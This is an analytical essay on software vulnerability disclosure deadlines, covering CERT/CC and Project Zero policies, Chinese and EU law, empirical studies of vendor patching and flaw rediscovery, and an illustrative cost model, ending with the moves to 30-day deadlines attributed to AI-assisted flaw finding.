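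This suits difficult repairs better than Project Zero's rule does, but it gives vendors more reason to think they can negotiate a later date. CERT/CC has tried to make these negotiations more orderly in Vultron, its proposed protocol for coordinating vulnerability reports. If a finder and a vendor want embargoes of different lengths, CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* advises them to accept the shorter one at once and treat the longer one as a request for an extension.

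Suppose a finder offers to keep a flaw secret for 30 days and the vendor asks for 90 in its published policy. The longest embargo both accept is the shorter of the two periods, 30 days, because only the vendor wants secrecy after that. The vendor can use those 30 days to argue for the other 60.

The same approach works when the vendor requests several extensions. If it asks to move the end of the embargo from day 30 to day 45, 60 or 90, the parties consider the earliest date first. If the finder accepts 45 and rejects 60, they stop there, since a finder who won't wait 60 days won't wait 90. The vendor may also ask for a short embargo while it checks whether the flaw is real, then propose a longer one once it knows how much work the fix will take. CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* encourages people to try again when a negotiation fails, particularly if the other side never answered.

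A flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of vendors, and one slow vendor could hold up all the others. CERT/CC therefore allows an embargo to end once enough of them are ready to release patches. It gives no formula for how many are enough, but says the parties should consider how much of the market those vendors serve, whether other companies must pass the patch on before users can install it, and what an attack could do to critical infrastructure or public safety. Ending the embargo at that point gets patches to those vendors' customers sooner, but customers of the remaining vendors will learn of the flaw before they have a patch.

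CERT/CC says that if somebody leaks the flaw, vendors, coordinators and finders should be ready to publish whatever advice they have. Even a statement that the vendor is working on the problem helps the people who run the product decide how to respond.

### When the deadline passes without a patch

Suppose the vendor in the invented clinic case still has no patch on day 90. Once the finder publishes, the clinics can take the login page offline or allow access only from their own offices. They can also search their records for the string that triggers the flaw to find out whether someone has already stolen files. A clinic that doesn't trust the vendor to fix the program can switch to a different program. The vendor's customers will also be asking when they will get a patch.

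These uses require different amounts of detail. A clinic can take a page offline after a one-line warning, but it can't search for the string without knowing what it is. With a flaw this simple, the finder can't give clinics the string without also telling criminals how to carry out the attack. She can share more about a more complicated flaw, because a description that helps defenders may still leave an attacker with much work to do.

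Project Zero relies on that gap to defend publishing without a patch. It says that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws neither helps nor hinders attackers much in the short term. It typically publishes only one part of what an attack needs, and building the rest takes skill and money. Attackers who can do that work could usually find another flaw instead. If they use the published one, they run a growing risk of detection once defenders know what to look for, and a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline.

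The argument is plausible for the products that Project Zero mostly studies, but it has limits. Project Zero itself says that less capable attackers wait for flaws that need little further work, such as simple mistakes in a program's logic, and the clinic's flaw is one of those. Patches also don't always follow soon. Among the flaws Project Zero reported in 2025, one in a Meta product took 148 days to fix, and three in a component called BigWave took about 200 days.

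The defence also depends on the number of unfixed flaws staying small. Project Zero accepted in November 2026 that delaying disclosure still had short-term benefits, after vendors warned that an abrupt change of policy could expose unfixed flaws to attackers. If finders published hundreds of unpatched flaws at once, attackers could choose the easiest to exploit, and defenders would struggle to apply a workaround for each.

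Betz's point that most customers do nothing still matters. Someone with a home computer is unlikely to read a technical report and switch off a Windows component. A company with security staff might, and a firm that sells software for blocking attacks might use the report to protect customers who have never heard of the flaw. If a product's users are mostly individuals and no workaround exists, publication does little beyond putting pressure on the vendor and giving users a reason to stop using the product.

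### When the vendor refuses to fix the flaw

Under the rules Project Zero described in July 2025, if a vendor said it wouldn't issue a patch, Project Zero published the report immediately instead of waiting for the 90 days to end. It marked the report "WontFix" and added its own assessment of the vendor's response.

A vendor might refuse to patch a flaw because it thinks the report is wrong. Project Zero then accepts the vendor's judgment and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. Publication harms nobody if the vendor is right, but a vendor that dismissed the report carelessly loses the chance to fix the flaw before it becomes public. Project Zero said that vendors assessed its reports much better as a result.

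The rule is harder to defend when the vendor agrees that the flaw is dangerous but cannot or will not repair it. Calling the flaw an ordinary bug doesn't make users any safer. The better argument is that after a refusal on day 10, waiting the other 80 days serves no purpose because no patch is coming, and users could spend that time applying a workaround or moving to another product. This argument fails if they can do neither. Immediate publication would then expose them with no protection coming, and its main benefit would be to press this vendor to reconsider and discourage others from refusing.

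Since November 2026, Project Zero's policy has allowed only three exceptions to its fixed disclosure date: active exploitation, details that someone else has already published, and a request from the vendor. Project Zero may no longer publish early because a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, so such a flaw would apparently stay private for the full period unless the vendor asks for publication.

### Laws that wait for a remedy

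The policies described so far are voluntary, so a finder can ignore them. China's *Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since September 2021, legally prohibit finders from publishing a flaw before the vendor has provided a way to repair it. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the case with the vendor and report to the authorities, who decide.

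CERT/CC followed a similar practice before October 2000, but other finders were free to publish. The Chinese rule removes that alternative. It prevents the kind of publication Microsoft objected to in 2015, and it also stops finders from pressuring a slow vendor by announcing a date. If the vendor never repairs the flaw, users have to rely on the authorities to decide that they should know.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers, who have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, including flaws in products they were already selling. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, which passes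 them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Most of the law applies from 11 December 2027.

Suppose the vendor confirms at noon on a Monday that attackers are using the clinic program's flaw. It must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. The second notification must include any measures already taken and any steps users can take, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*. The final report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" is available, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. So if the vendor releases a workaround on day 10, the final report is due by day 24, even if the patch is still months away.

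If the vendor has neither a patch nor a mitigation, the 14 days do not start. But for a severe security incident, such as an attacker taking over the system a manufacturer uses to send out updates, the Act requires a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a remedy.

The Act doesn't set a date on which finders may publish, and it doesn't require manufacturers to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, however serious. A manufacturer counts as aware of an attack once it is reasonably certain after an initial assessment, which must be prompt. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, saw a risk of underreporting if manufacturers alone judged the evidence. But other organisations also watch for attacks, and a manufacturer that stays silent may later turn out to have broken the law.

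The national team may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, such as when sharing it would create a serious security risk. Ruohonen and Timmers thought the conditions for delay were so loose that they might cover most cases. The European Commission has since specified these conditions further in a separate regulation, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

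Manufacturers must also tell affected users about an exploited flaw after they become aware of it, even if they have no patch.

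## Does the threat of publication make vendors fix faster?

Vendors meet Project Zero's deadline for most of the flaws it reports. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, a success rate of 95.5%. It is hard to say whether the deadline made vendors faster, because nobody knows how many of these flaws they would have fixed within 90 days anyway.

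### Project Zero's record

The 95.5% counts patches that arrived during the 14-day grace period as on time. Project Zero also gives figures for the period since it introduced the grace period in February 2015, so the earlier figures can be calculated by subtraction. Vendors fixed 83% of the earlier flaws within 90 days and 85% of the later ones. In ten years they barely got better at meeting the 90-day deadline, and most of the improvement in the on-time rate came from the two extra weeks. Vendors may have sped up as soon as Project Zero started, but these figures begin too late to test that.

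On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began publishing tables of its reports, with the date of each fix. The last two rows below come from these tables, which cover flaws reported since 1 June 2025. The 2026 row includes only flaws whose 90-day deadline had passed by 3 November.

| Flaws reported | Number | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed on days 91 to 104 | Fixed later or still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2015 | 204 | 83% | No grace period | 17% missed day 90 |
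| 13 February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| 2026 | 46 | 80% | 7% | 13% |

The 13% that makes the recent rows look worse represents only five flaws in one row and six in the other. Three of the five were in a single component and were fixed on the same day. Of the six, one was only two days past its deadline, and the other five were in Google's own Pixel and Android products. Google can hardly doubt that Project Zero will publish, so the threat alone was apparently not enough to get those five fixed on time.

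The median fix time in the 2025 table is 75 days. In the 2026 table, Project Zero lists 57 fixed flaws with a median of 42 days, but that figure makes vendors look faster than they were, because a flaw that Project Zero reported in September can appear among the fixed ones only if its vendor fixed it quickly. The median for the 46 flaws in the last row is about 70 days if the unfixed ones are counted as slower than the rest.

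The timing of the fixes is more informative. Of the 84 flaws in the last two rows, vendors fixed 20 in the first 35 days, 18 in the next 35, and 35 between day 70 and day 104, when the grace period ends. They fixed only four after that, and seven were still open when Project Zero last updated the tables. Of the flaws still open at the start of each period, vendors fixed 24% in the first, 28% in the second, and 76% in the third.

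We would expect that jump if vendors were working to the deadline, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Vendors often fix several flaws in one release, and some repairs may take about 80 days anyway. Working to a deadline can also slow a vendor down. An engineer who could finish in 40 days may leave the job until day 80, and the table would look the same as if the deadline had sped up a repair that would otherwise have taken six months.

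Users can also remain exposed after a vendor fixes a flaw by the deadline. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that use the component in phones or other products have not yet passed the fix on. For 46 of the 57 fixed flaws in the 2026 table, Project Zero lists as unknown the date when the fix first reached a user's device.

### Comparing vendors with themselves

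Project Zero gives two examples of vendors that improved. One became 40% faster over seven years at responding to flaws in the same product, and another began releasing security updates twice as regularly. Looking at a single product avoids differences between products, but a vendor's staff, tools and release schedule can also change in seven years. Project Zero doesn't name either vendor or say how many others it examined, so these may be its best cases.

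Before Google's researchers set deadlines, they saw some fixes take more than six months. If those were typical, a median of 70 to 75 days is a large improvement, though vendors may have improved for other reasons.

The 2020 trial, which rewarded a quick patch with more time for users to install it, came closer to an experiment. Willis saw no significant change in development time. Vendors may respond to the deadline but not to a reward for beating it, or they may already have been working about as fast as they could. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because every vendor had the same deadline before and after.

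### Do vendors patch public flaws sooner?

In an independent study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare flaws that became public with flaws that only the vendor knew about. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than other vendors.

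*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, tried to reproduce the result using the original data, which had been released and cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors patched privately disclosed flaws sooner than public ones. The blogger suspected that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors deal with those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that private disclosure made patches take 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a revised model.

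This conclusion seems to be backwards. The model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private disclosure means that patches come sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are also positive, which matches the original finding that those patches came faster. On this reading, whether public disclosure went with faster patches depends on the year. Among flaws of average severity, private ones from 2001 were patched at nearly three times the rate of public ones, while private ones from 2003 were patched at a rate about 30% lower. The blogger also describes the model's fit as very poor. This re-analysis should not be counted as a replication, and it is a reason to be less confident in the 137% figure.

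Even the original estimate measures the effect of publication, which is slightly different from the effect of a deadline. Once a flaw is public, the vendor faces attackers who can read about it and customers who want an answer. A deadline is supposed to work earlier, while the flaw is still secret, by threatening publication. A vendor might ignore the threat and hurry only once the flaw is published, or it might finish the patch early to avoid that.

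One of the 2006 results addresses the question more directly, finding that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. By 2001 CERT/CC was publishing flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch existed, so the result is consistent with deadlines making vendors respond faster. But Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as CERT/CC's stronger lines of communication with vendors and the value of its analysis.

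### What publication does to attacks

If a deadline passes without a patch and the finder publishes the flaw as she said she would, users bear the harm. To estimate that harm, we need to know how much publication increases attacks.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to attract attacks. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted the attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

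The researchers first looked at how attacks on each flaw changed over time, using flaws that were still secret as a comparison group. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per machine per day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw added 0.25, though that increase could be due to chance.

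Their other models gave very different estimates. In one, a patch for a public flaw added 0.17 attacks a day, and in another it removed about 31 a day. Publication increased attacks in all of them, so the direction of that effect is more believable than any estimate of its size. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Attackers seem to have learned more from patches than from descriptions. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after when a patch came out at the same time. This gives some support to finders who publish on the deadline, because the patch they would otherwise wait for also helps attackers, though users can protect themselves by installing it.

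A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure brought a higher risk of a first attack than more limited disclosure did, and that attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks stayed the same, but more of them came early in the flaw's life. Early attacks may do little harm if users already have a patch, but if the vendor is still two months from finishing one, they reach people who have nothing to install.

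Keeping a flaw secret can leave people exposed to attackers who already know about it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

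Both sides of the disclosure argument can cite those figures. Someone attacked through one of these flaws in month three would have been better off with a warning, but far more people came under attack once the flaw was public. Counting attacks doesn't settle which was worse, since a few attacks on well-chosen targets may do more damage than thousands of automated attempts, many of which fail because the user has patched.

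### Project Zero's reply

Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, partly because attackers have reused the flaws it published at a missed deadline about as often as those it published after a patch. The comparison is sensible, since the same team chose the targets and wrote the reports for both groups. But Project Zero gives no counts of reuse for either group. The first group had only 95 flaws, so if reuse is rare, even a doubling would be hard to notice.

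Other data partly support the claim. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's summary, Allen Householder and four co-authors examined 75,807 catalogued flaws in 2020 and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. Most flaws therefore never get a public exploit.

But when an exploit does appear, it can come quickly. The median time to publication in that study was two days, although the mean was 91 days because some took years. Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner of the security company Mandiant reported an average time to exploitation of five days for 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers used.

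The four slowest patches in the 2025 table arrived 58 to 111 days after the deadline, so attackers would have had time to act even at the honeypots' 40-day average. The team publishes only about nine unpatched flaws a year, so it may well have avoided serious harm so far, but no one can check that from its published figures.

### Jumping the queue

A vendor has a limited number of people who can repair security flaws, and a deadline affects which flaw they repair first. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. If an engineer spends a week on a flaw that Project Zero reported while a more dangerous one waits, Project Zero's record improves even though users are less safe.

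Project Zero answers that more finders should set deadlines. Vendors would then have to rank flaws by potential harm and pay for enough staff to fix all the important ones. But if every report has a deadline and a vendor doesn't hire more engineers, it will miss some deadlines, and it may still start with reports from the finder who causes the most embarrassment.

This also makes the effect of deadlines harder to measure. If a researcher finds that a vendor fixes flaws with deadlines in 60 days and others in 120, some of that gap may exist because the vendor delayed the other fixes to meet the deadlines. Deadlines could therefore have sped up the vendor's fixes overall by much less than 60 days, or not at all.

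Hurrying may produce worse patches too. Project Zero says that on several occasions a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw, and that Project Zero helped correct it. The Zero Day Initiative saw enough faulty patches that in 2022 it announced separate deadlines for flaws left behind by incomplete ones. This doesn't show that deadlines cause bad patches, since a vendor with unlimited time can also fix the wrong thing. But in a record of fixes by day 90, a bad patch appears as a success unless somebody reopens the case.

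### The missing comparison

Researchers could test whether deadlines work by reporting similar flaws to similar vendors and setting a deadline for a randomly chosen half. Project Zero sets a deadline for nearly every flaw it reports, so it has no comparison group. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues modelled patch times as depending on the flaw, the patch, the vendor and the software, so a fair comparison would have to hold all four constant.

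A fair test of deadlines would also have to compare reports of similar quality. Project Zero sends vendors a detailed technical description, often suggests code for a patch and will help test it. A vendor might quickly fix a flaw reported this way even without a deadline. Most of the vendors in Project Zero's recent tables are also large companies, such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, which have security staff and a reputation to protect.

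Smaller organisations can behave very differently. In February 2023, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij wrote to 89 Dutch municipalities about a supplier whose default settings let its other customers send email in the municipalities' names (*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, 2023). Each municipality could solve the problem by asking the supplier for a restriction or by changing its own email settings. The message didn't threaten publication on any date. Just under 40% of the municipalities with a disclosure policy solved the problem, compared with fewer than 30% of those without one.

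The gap between this figure and Project Zero's 95.5% is weaker evidence for deadlines than it looks, because the two cases differ in almost every other way. The municipalities were users of somebody else's product, and many had no working way to receive a security report, so a deadline could not have put pressure on them. One had a clear reporting page, but nobody outside the organisation could reach the email address on it.

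Public records don't supply the missing data. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected the dates available on 3 November 2026 for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them and found a dated patch for 15.7%. The records never included the date when somebody reported the flaw to the vendor, so nobody could use them to calculate how long any vendor had taken to respond.

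The available dates are not always reliable. In the first version of Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's measurement, 40% of the dates recorded as exploitation were actually dates when someone published exploit code. Among flaws patched after they were exploited, correcting this error cut the median delay between exploitation and patch from 39.5 days to 10.6. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that a newer record format has fields for when a vendor received a report, acknowledged it and had a fix available. If publishers filled in those fields, and finders also recorded whether they had set a deadline, researchers could at least compare flaws with and without deadlines across many vendors.

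## How long should an embargo last?

Economists define the best deadline as the one that minimizes the combined cost of attacks to users and repairs to the vendor. Nobody has turned this into a reliable number of days, but the economists' models show which facts the number depends on. Researchers have tried to measure one of those facts, how often a second person finds the same flaw.

### Why vendors would choose a later date

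*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor and a "social planner", a body like CERT/CC that wants to minimise the total cost to everyone. The planner decides how long to keep the flaw secret and threatens to publish it if the vendor has no patch by then. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) summarises an early version of the model and its two main assumptions: a fast repair costs the vendor more than a slow one, and attackers become more likely to find the flaw on their own as time passes.

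To see how the threat works, suppose that finishing a patch in 90 days instead of 180 costs a vendor an extra $100,000 and saves its customers $1 million in losses from attacks. Society gains if the vendor hurries. But if the vendor would bear only $50,000 of those losses, through lost sales and support calls, it does better by taking 180 days. Now suppose the planner announces that she will publish the flaw on day 90. If customers' anger about a public, unpatched flaw would cost the vendor another $80,000, taking 180 days would cost it $130,000 in total, so it spends the $100,000 to finish in 90.

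If hurrying would cost the vendor $200,000, the threat of publication fails. The vendor misses the date, and the planner has to publish a flaw that has no patch.

Arora, Telang and Xu found that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy gives the lowest cost. Vendors patch too slowly without a deadline, so a planner should set a shorter one than they would like. Some vendors will miss the deadline and their users will suffer attacks, but the planner accepts this because the deadline makes other vendors patch faster. The result held when the model allowed for users who don't install patches.

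This supports having a deadline, but "shorter than the vendor would like" could mean 45 days or 170. Ozment also complained that the early version did not weigh the harm from publishing early against the risk that attackers would rediscover the flaw, a comparison needed to set a specific date.

### One date for every flaw, or many?

In 2005, Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan built a rival model, which Ozment also summarises. It included the vendor, the coordinator, the finder and the users, and allowed any period from immediate publication to permanent secrecy. They found that no single policy was always best, and that the coordinator should vary the period according to how much the patch costs to make, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the product. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no policy can guarantee that all of them will release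 a patch.

On this account CERT/CC is right to keep its discretion, and Project Zero's uniform 90 days is too long for some flaws and too short for others. But a coordinator who uses discretion needs to know what the repair will cost, and the vendor, who knows this best, has a reason to exaggerate. A finder who sets the same deadline for everyone can't adjust it to each flaw, but she doesn't have to judge the vendor's excuses. Which policy is better depends on how much flaws differ and how honestly vendors describe them, and neither model establishes that.

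*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a third game, in which releasing an update discloses the flaw. Users differ in how much trouble an update causes them, so some don't install it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when a hacker can easily search for unknown flaws, because he might well have found this one anyway. Otherwise he probably never would have, and the update points him to it while some users remain unprotected. The model covers whether to release an update, so it can't give the length of an embargo, but like the other two games, it depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without help.

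### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that this almost never happens. He examined 1,391 flaws and estimated that finding half of them took about two and a half years, even on the more optimistic of two models that fitted the data. He concluded that most products contain so many flaws that finding a few makes little difference, and that an attacker is unlikely to find the same ones as a researcher. Patches and reports would then mostly alert attackers to flaws they would have missed. If he was right, the best embargo would be permanent, and it might be better not to look for flaws at all.

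The argument depends on how many flaws the product has. Suppose attackers find ten flaws this year, and every flaw is equally easy to find. If the product has 1,000 flaws, the chance that attackers find a particular one is 1%. If it has 50, the chance is 20%. The argument also depends on the flaws being equally easy to find, which is doubtful.

Ozment challenged both points. He dated the flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD and found two models that fitted the data. In both, the number of remaining flaws was falling, with an estimated four to eleven left after thirty months. The evidence was weak because the sample was small and other models might also have fitted it. His later work with a larger sample found a slower decline.

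Ozment's count of actual rediscoveries was more informative. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. When a bulletin credited several people for the same flaw, Ozment asked them or checked their published reports to see whether they had worked separately. For 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7%), at least two finders had discovered the flaw independently before Microsoft released its patch. Where he could date the second report, it came between six days and more than a year after the first.

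Ozment thought this was an underestimate. Microsoft may not have credited every later report, and the count stops when the patch comes out, usually within three months. For the 14 flaws, the median time from first report to patch was longer, at about 110 days. That fits the idea that waiting gives more people time to find a flaw, though 14 cases are too few to establish it.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a larger sample of more than 2,600 flaws, most of them rated high or critical. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it before it became public. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it varied a great deal between products:

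| Product | Flaws rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| OpenSSL, a cryptographic library | About 3.5% (2 of 57) |

Herr and colleagues revised these figures after readers commented on the first version of the paper. In that version, some of the Chrome duplicates were cases where Google's automatic testing system, or one person, had reported the same flaw twice. Herr and colleagues then checked the duplicates by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell. An earlier study by Matthew Finifter and two co-authors had put Chrome's rate at only 4.6%, so even for a single browser the rate depends heavily on how researchers count duplicates.

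Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a much lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They had access to a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use before the vendor knows of them. Herr and colleagues report that, in an average year, other people found and made public 5.76% of the collection. Over 90 days or less, the share was under 1%. An average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint.

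These studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that somebody had kept secret and checked whether they later became public, so they would have missed anyone else who found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues started with flaws reported to vendors, often for a reward, in some of the most closely examined software in the world. The flaws in a private collection may also be harder to find, since an obvious one would soon lose its value.

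People also tend to search in the same places. They use similar tools, and when somebody describes a new kind of flaw, others look for more examples of it. Several of the Android duplicates were related to Stagefright, a flaw in how phones handled media files, which attracted wide attention in 2015. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

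A long embargo could be more dangerous than the average rediscovery rate suggests, because whatever led the finder to the flaw may be leading other people to it in the same month. For Android and Chrome, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the initial report. But they stopped counting when a flaw became public, so a flaw that the vendor fixed and disclosed in five weeks could not be counted as rediscovered in month three. This cutoff may explain some of the early peak.

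A finder needs to know the chance that an attacker will find the flaw, and none of these figures measures that. Ozment counted people who reported flaws to the vendor, as did Herr and colleagues. Attackers don't report the flaws they find, and they may be fewer than researchers or better at finding flaws.

### An illustrative model

The following model is only an illustration of how much the rediscovery rate matters to the choice of a deadline. It is simpler than the economists' models and doesn't come from any of the studies above.

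- F is the number of days the fix takes. The model assumes that every user is safe from that day.
- T is the day on which the finder publishes the details.
- r is the daily rate at which attackers find a flaw that is still secret.
- a is the harm per day once attackers know the flaw but the public doesn't.
- b is the harm per day once the flaw is public and still has no patch.

If attackers find the flaw at a constant rate r, the chance that they have found it by day T is 1 − e^(−rT). A rate that gives them a 20% chance in the first 90 days gives them a 36% chance by day 180, because the second 90 days add a fifth of the remaining 80%.

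Suppose the finder is about to publish, with no fix ready, and considers waiting one more day. Users would then face an expected harm of a(1 − e^(−rT)) from attackers who may already know the flaw. They would avoid b, the harm from a public flaw. Each day's delay therefore changes the expected harm by

a(1 − e^(−rT)) − b

The first part can get close to a but never reaches it, so if b is at least as large as a, the result is always negative and waiting reduces the harm. Normally b should be larger, because publication adds new attackers to any who already know. If the vendor will finish on day F whatever the finder does, she should wait until then. On these assumptions, vendors who oppose fixed deadlines are right.

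A deadline pays only if one of the assumptions is wrong. Either users can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, which lowers b, or the threat of publication makes the vendor finish sooner, which lowers F. (If no fix is possible, F is infinite and a deadline can't shorten it.)

### When users can protect themselves

Suppose b would be twice a, but publication lets users prevent 90% of the harm, for example by switching off the affected feature. The harm after publication is then 0.2a per day. With a 20% chance of rediscovery in 90 days, the expected harm from secrecy reaches 0.2a per day on day 90. Publishing is therefore better than waiting only after day 90, even if the vendor never speeds up.

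This is the only version of the model that produces a date by itself. That date matches Project Zero's deadline only because of the numbers chosen. If users could prevent only half of the harm, b would again equal a, and the finder should wait for the fix. The calculation therefore suits a professionally run web server better than a home computer.

### When the deadline speeds up the fix

Suppose that users can do nothing until they have a patch, and again that attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw in 90 days. If the vendor takes 180 days to release a patch and the flaw stays secret throughout, the expected harm is about 34.8a, or as much as about 35 days of attacks by somebody who knew the flaw. If the vendor takes 90 days, the expected harm is about 9.3a.

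Halving the repair time removes almost three quarters of the harm, because attackers have less time to find the flaw and, if they find it, less time to use it.

The deadline saves about 25.5a but harms users whose vendors miss it. About 4.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported had no patch when it published them. If each of those patches arrives 30 days late, flaws are public and unpatched for an average of 4.5% of 30 days, or 1.35 days, and the average harm is 1.35b. The deadline therefore reduces total harm as long as b is less than about 19 times a.

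The threshold falls quickly as the rediscovery rate drops. The table uses the same deadline and the same share of late vendors, with Ozment's 7.7% taken as a 90-day rate.

| Chance of rediscovery in 90 days | Harm with a 180-day fix | Harm with a 90-day fix | The deadline pays until b is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, close to the overall rate for Android | 34.8a | 9.3a | 19 times a |
| 7.7%, the rate for Microsoft's flaws | 13.7a | 3.5a | 7.5 times a |
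| 1.5%, from RAND's yearly figure | 2.6a | 0.7a | 1.4 times a |

With RAND's figure, the deadline is barely worth having, because its benefit disappears if publication makes attacks 50% worse. People who disagree about how common rediscovery is can therefore disagree about deadlines even if they agree about how vendors behave.

They may also disagree about b. Nobody has measured its average, which could plausibly be two or three times a, or more than 20 times a. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks increased after disclosure by a factor of up to 100,000. If harm rose that steeply, no deadline in the table would come close to being worthwhile. But that figure is the maximum among flaws that attackers used, and in the honeypot study attackers ignored most flaws.

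The time the vendor would have taken without a deadline matters just as much. The 180 days fit Google's early complaint that many fixes took more than six months. If a vendor would have finished in 120 days anyway, the deadline saves only about 6.9a, and at the 20% rate it is no longer worthwhile once b reaches about five times a. A deadline can do harm even when every vendor meets it. If a vendor lets a 40-day repair slip to day 80 because it has until day 90, the expected harm rises from 1.9a to 7.4a.

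The assumption of a constant rate matters less. At the opposite extreme, attackers find one flaw in five immediately and never find the others. The expected harm is then 36a for a 180-day fix and 18a for a 90-day fix, and the deadline reduces expected harm until b reaches about 13 times a, instead of 19 times.

If attackers are known to be using the flaw already, users suffer the full a every day from the start. The harm totals 90a if the fix takes 90 days, and each day the vendor saves spares users a. Pressing the vendor to work faster then does much more good than usual, which is a good reason for a shorter deadline.

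### If rediscovery becomes more common

None of the studies from before 2025 found a rate as high as 50% in 90 days. If the rate rose that far, the expected harm while waiting 90 days for a fix would be about 25.1a, nearly three times as much as at the 20% rate. For a 30-day wait, it would be about 3.2a.

The date also moves in the version where users can prevent 90% of the harm themselves. The finder should then publish on day 29 instead of day 90, because attackers would now have a 20% chance of finding the flaw by day 29.

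For users who have to wait for a patch, a 30-day deadline is worth setting only if nearly all vendors can meet it. If some vendors still need 90 days, their flaws will be public and unpatched for 60 days. The shorter deadline then does more good than harm only if fewer than about 36% of vendors are that slow when b equals a, or fewer than about 7% when b is five times a.

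## Why are disclosure deadlines being cut to 30 days?

Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026, and both gave AI as the reason. Large language models can now find software flaws and help write code to exploit them. If a researcher's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model may find it too, so the flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Both organisations are moving to 30 days for serious flaws, but they disagree about what should happen after a patch is released and whether severity should matter.

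### Two versions of 30 days

Project Zero calls its policy of 13 November "Full X", where X is the number of days between reporting a flaw and publishing it. X is 90 at first, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the 30-day adoption window and the 14-day grace period, Help Net Security reports.

One change favours vendors. Willis explained that when Project Zero found a variant of a flaw it had already reported, its policy since 2020 had been to add the details to the existing report, even if that report was already public. Project Zero has dropped that rule, so vendors will presumably get the full period before disclosure for variants too.

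Anthropic's policy of March 2026 gave vendors 90 days, plus 14 more on request if they were making progress. It said Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, but also that Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. VulnCheck pointed out that these statements appear to contradict each other. They are compatible if Anthropic meant to publish a summary first and the full details later, but the policy should make this clear to maintainers.

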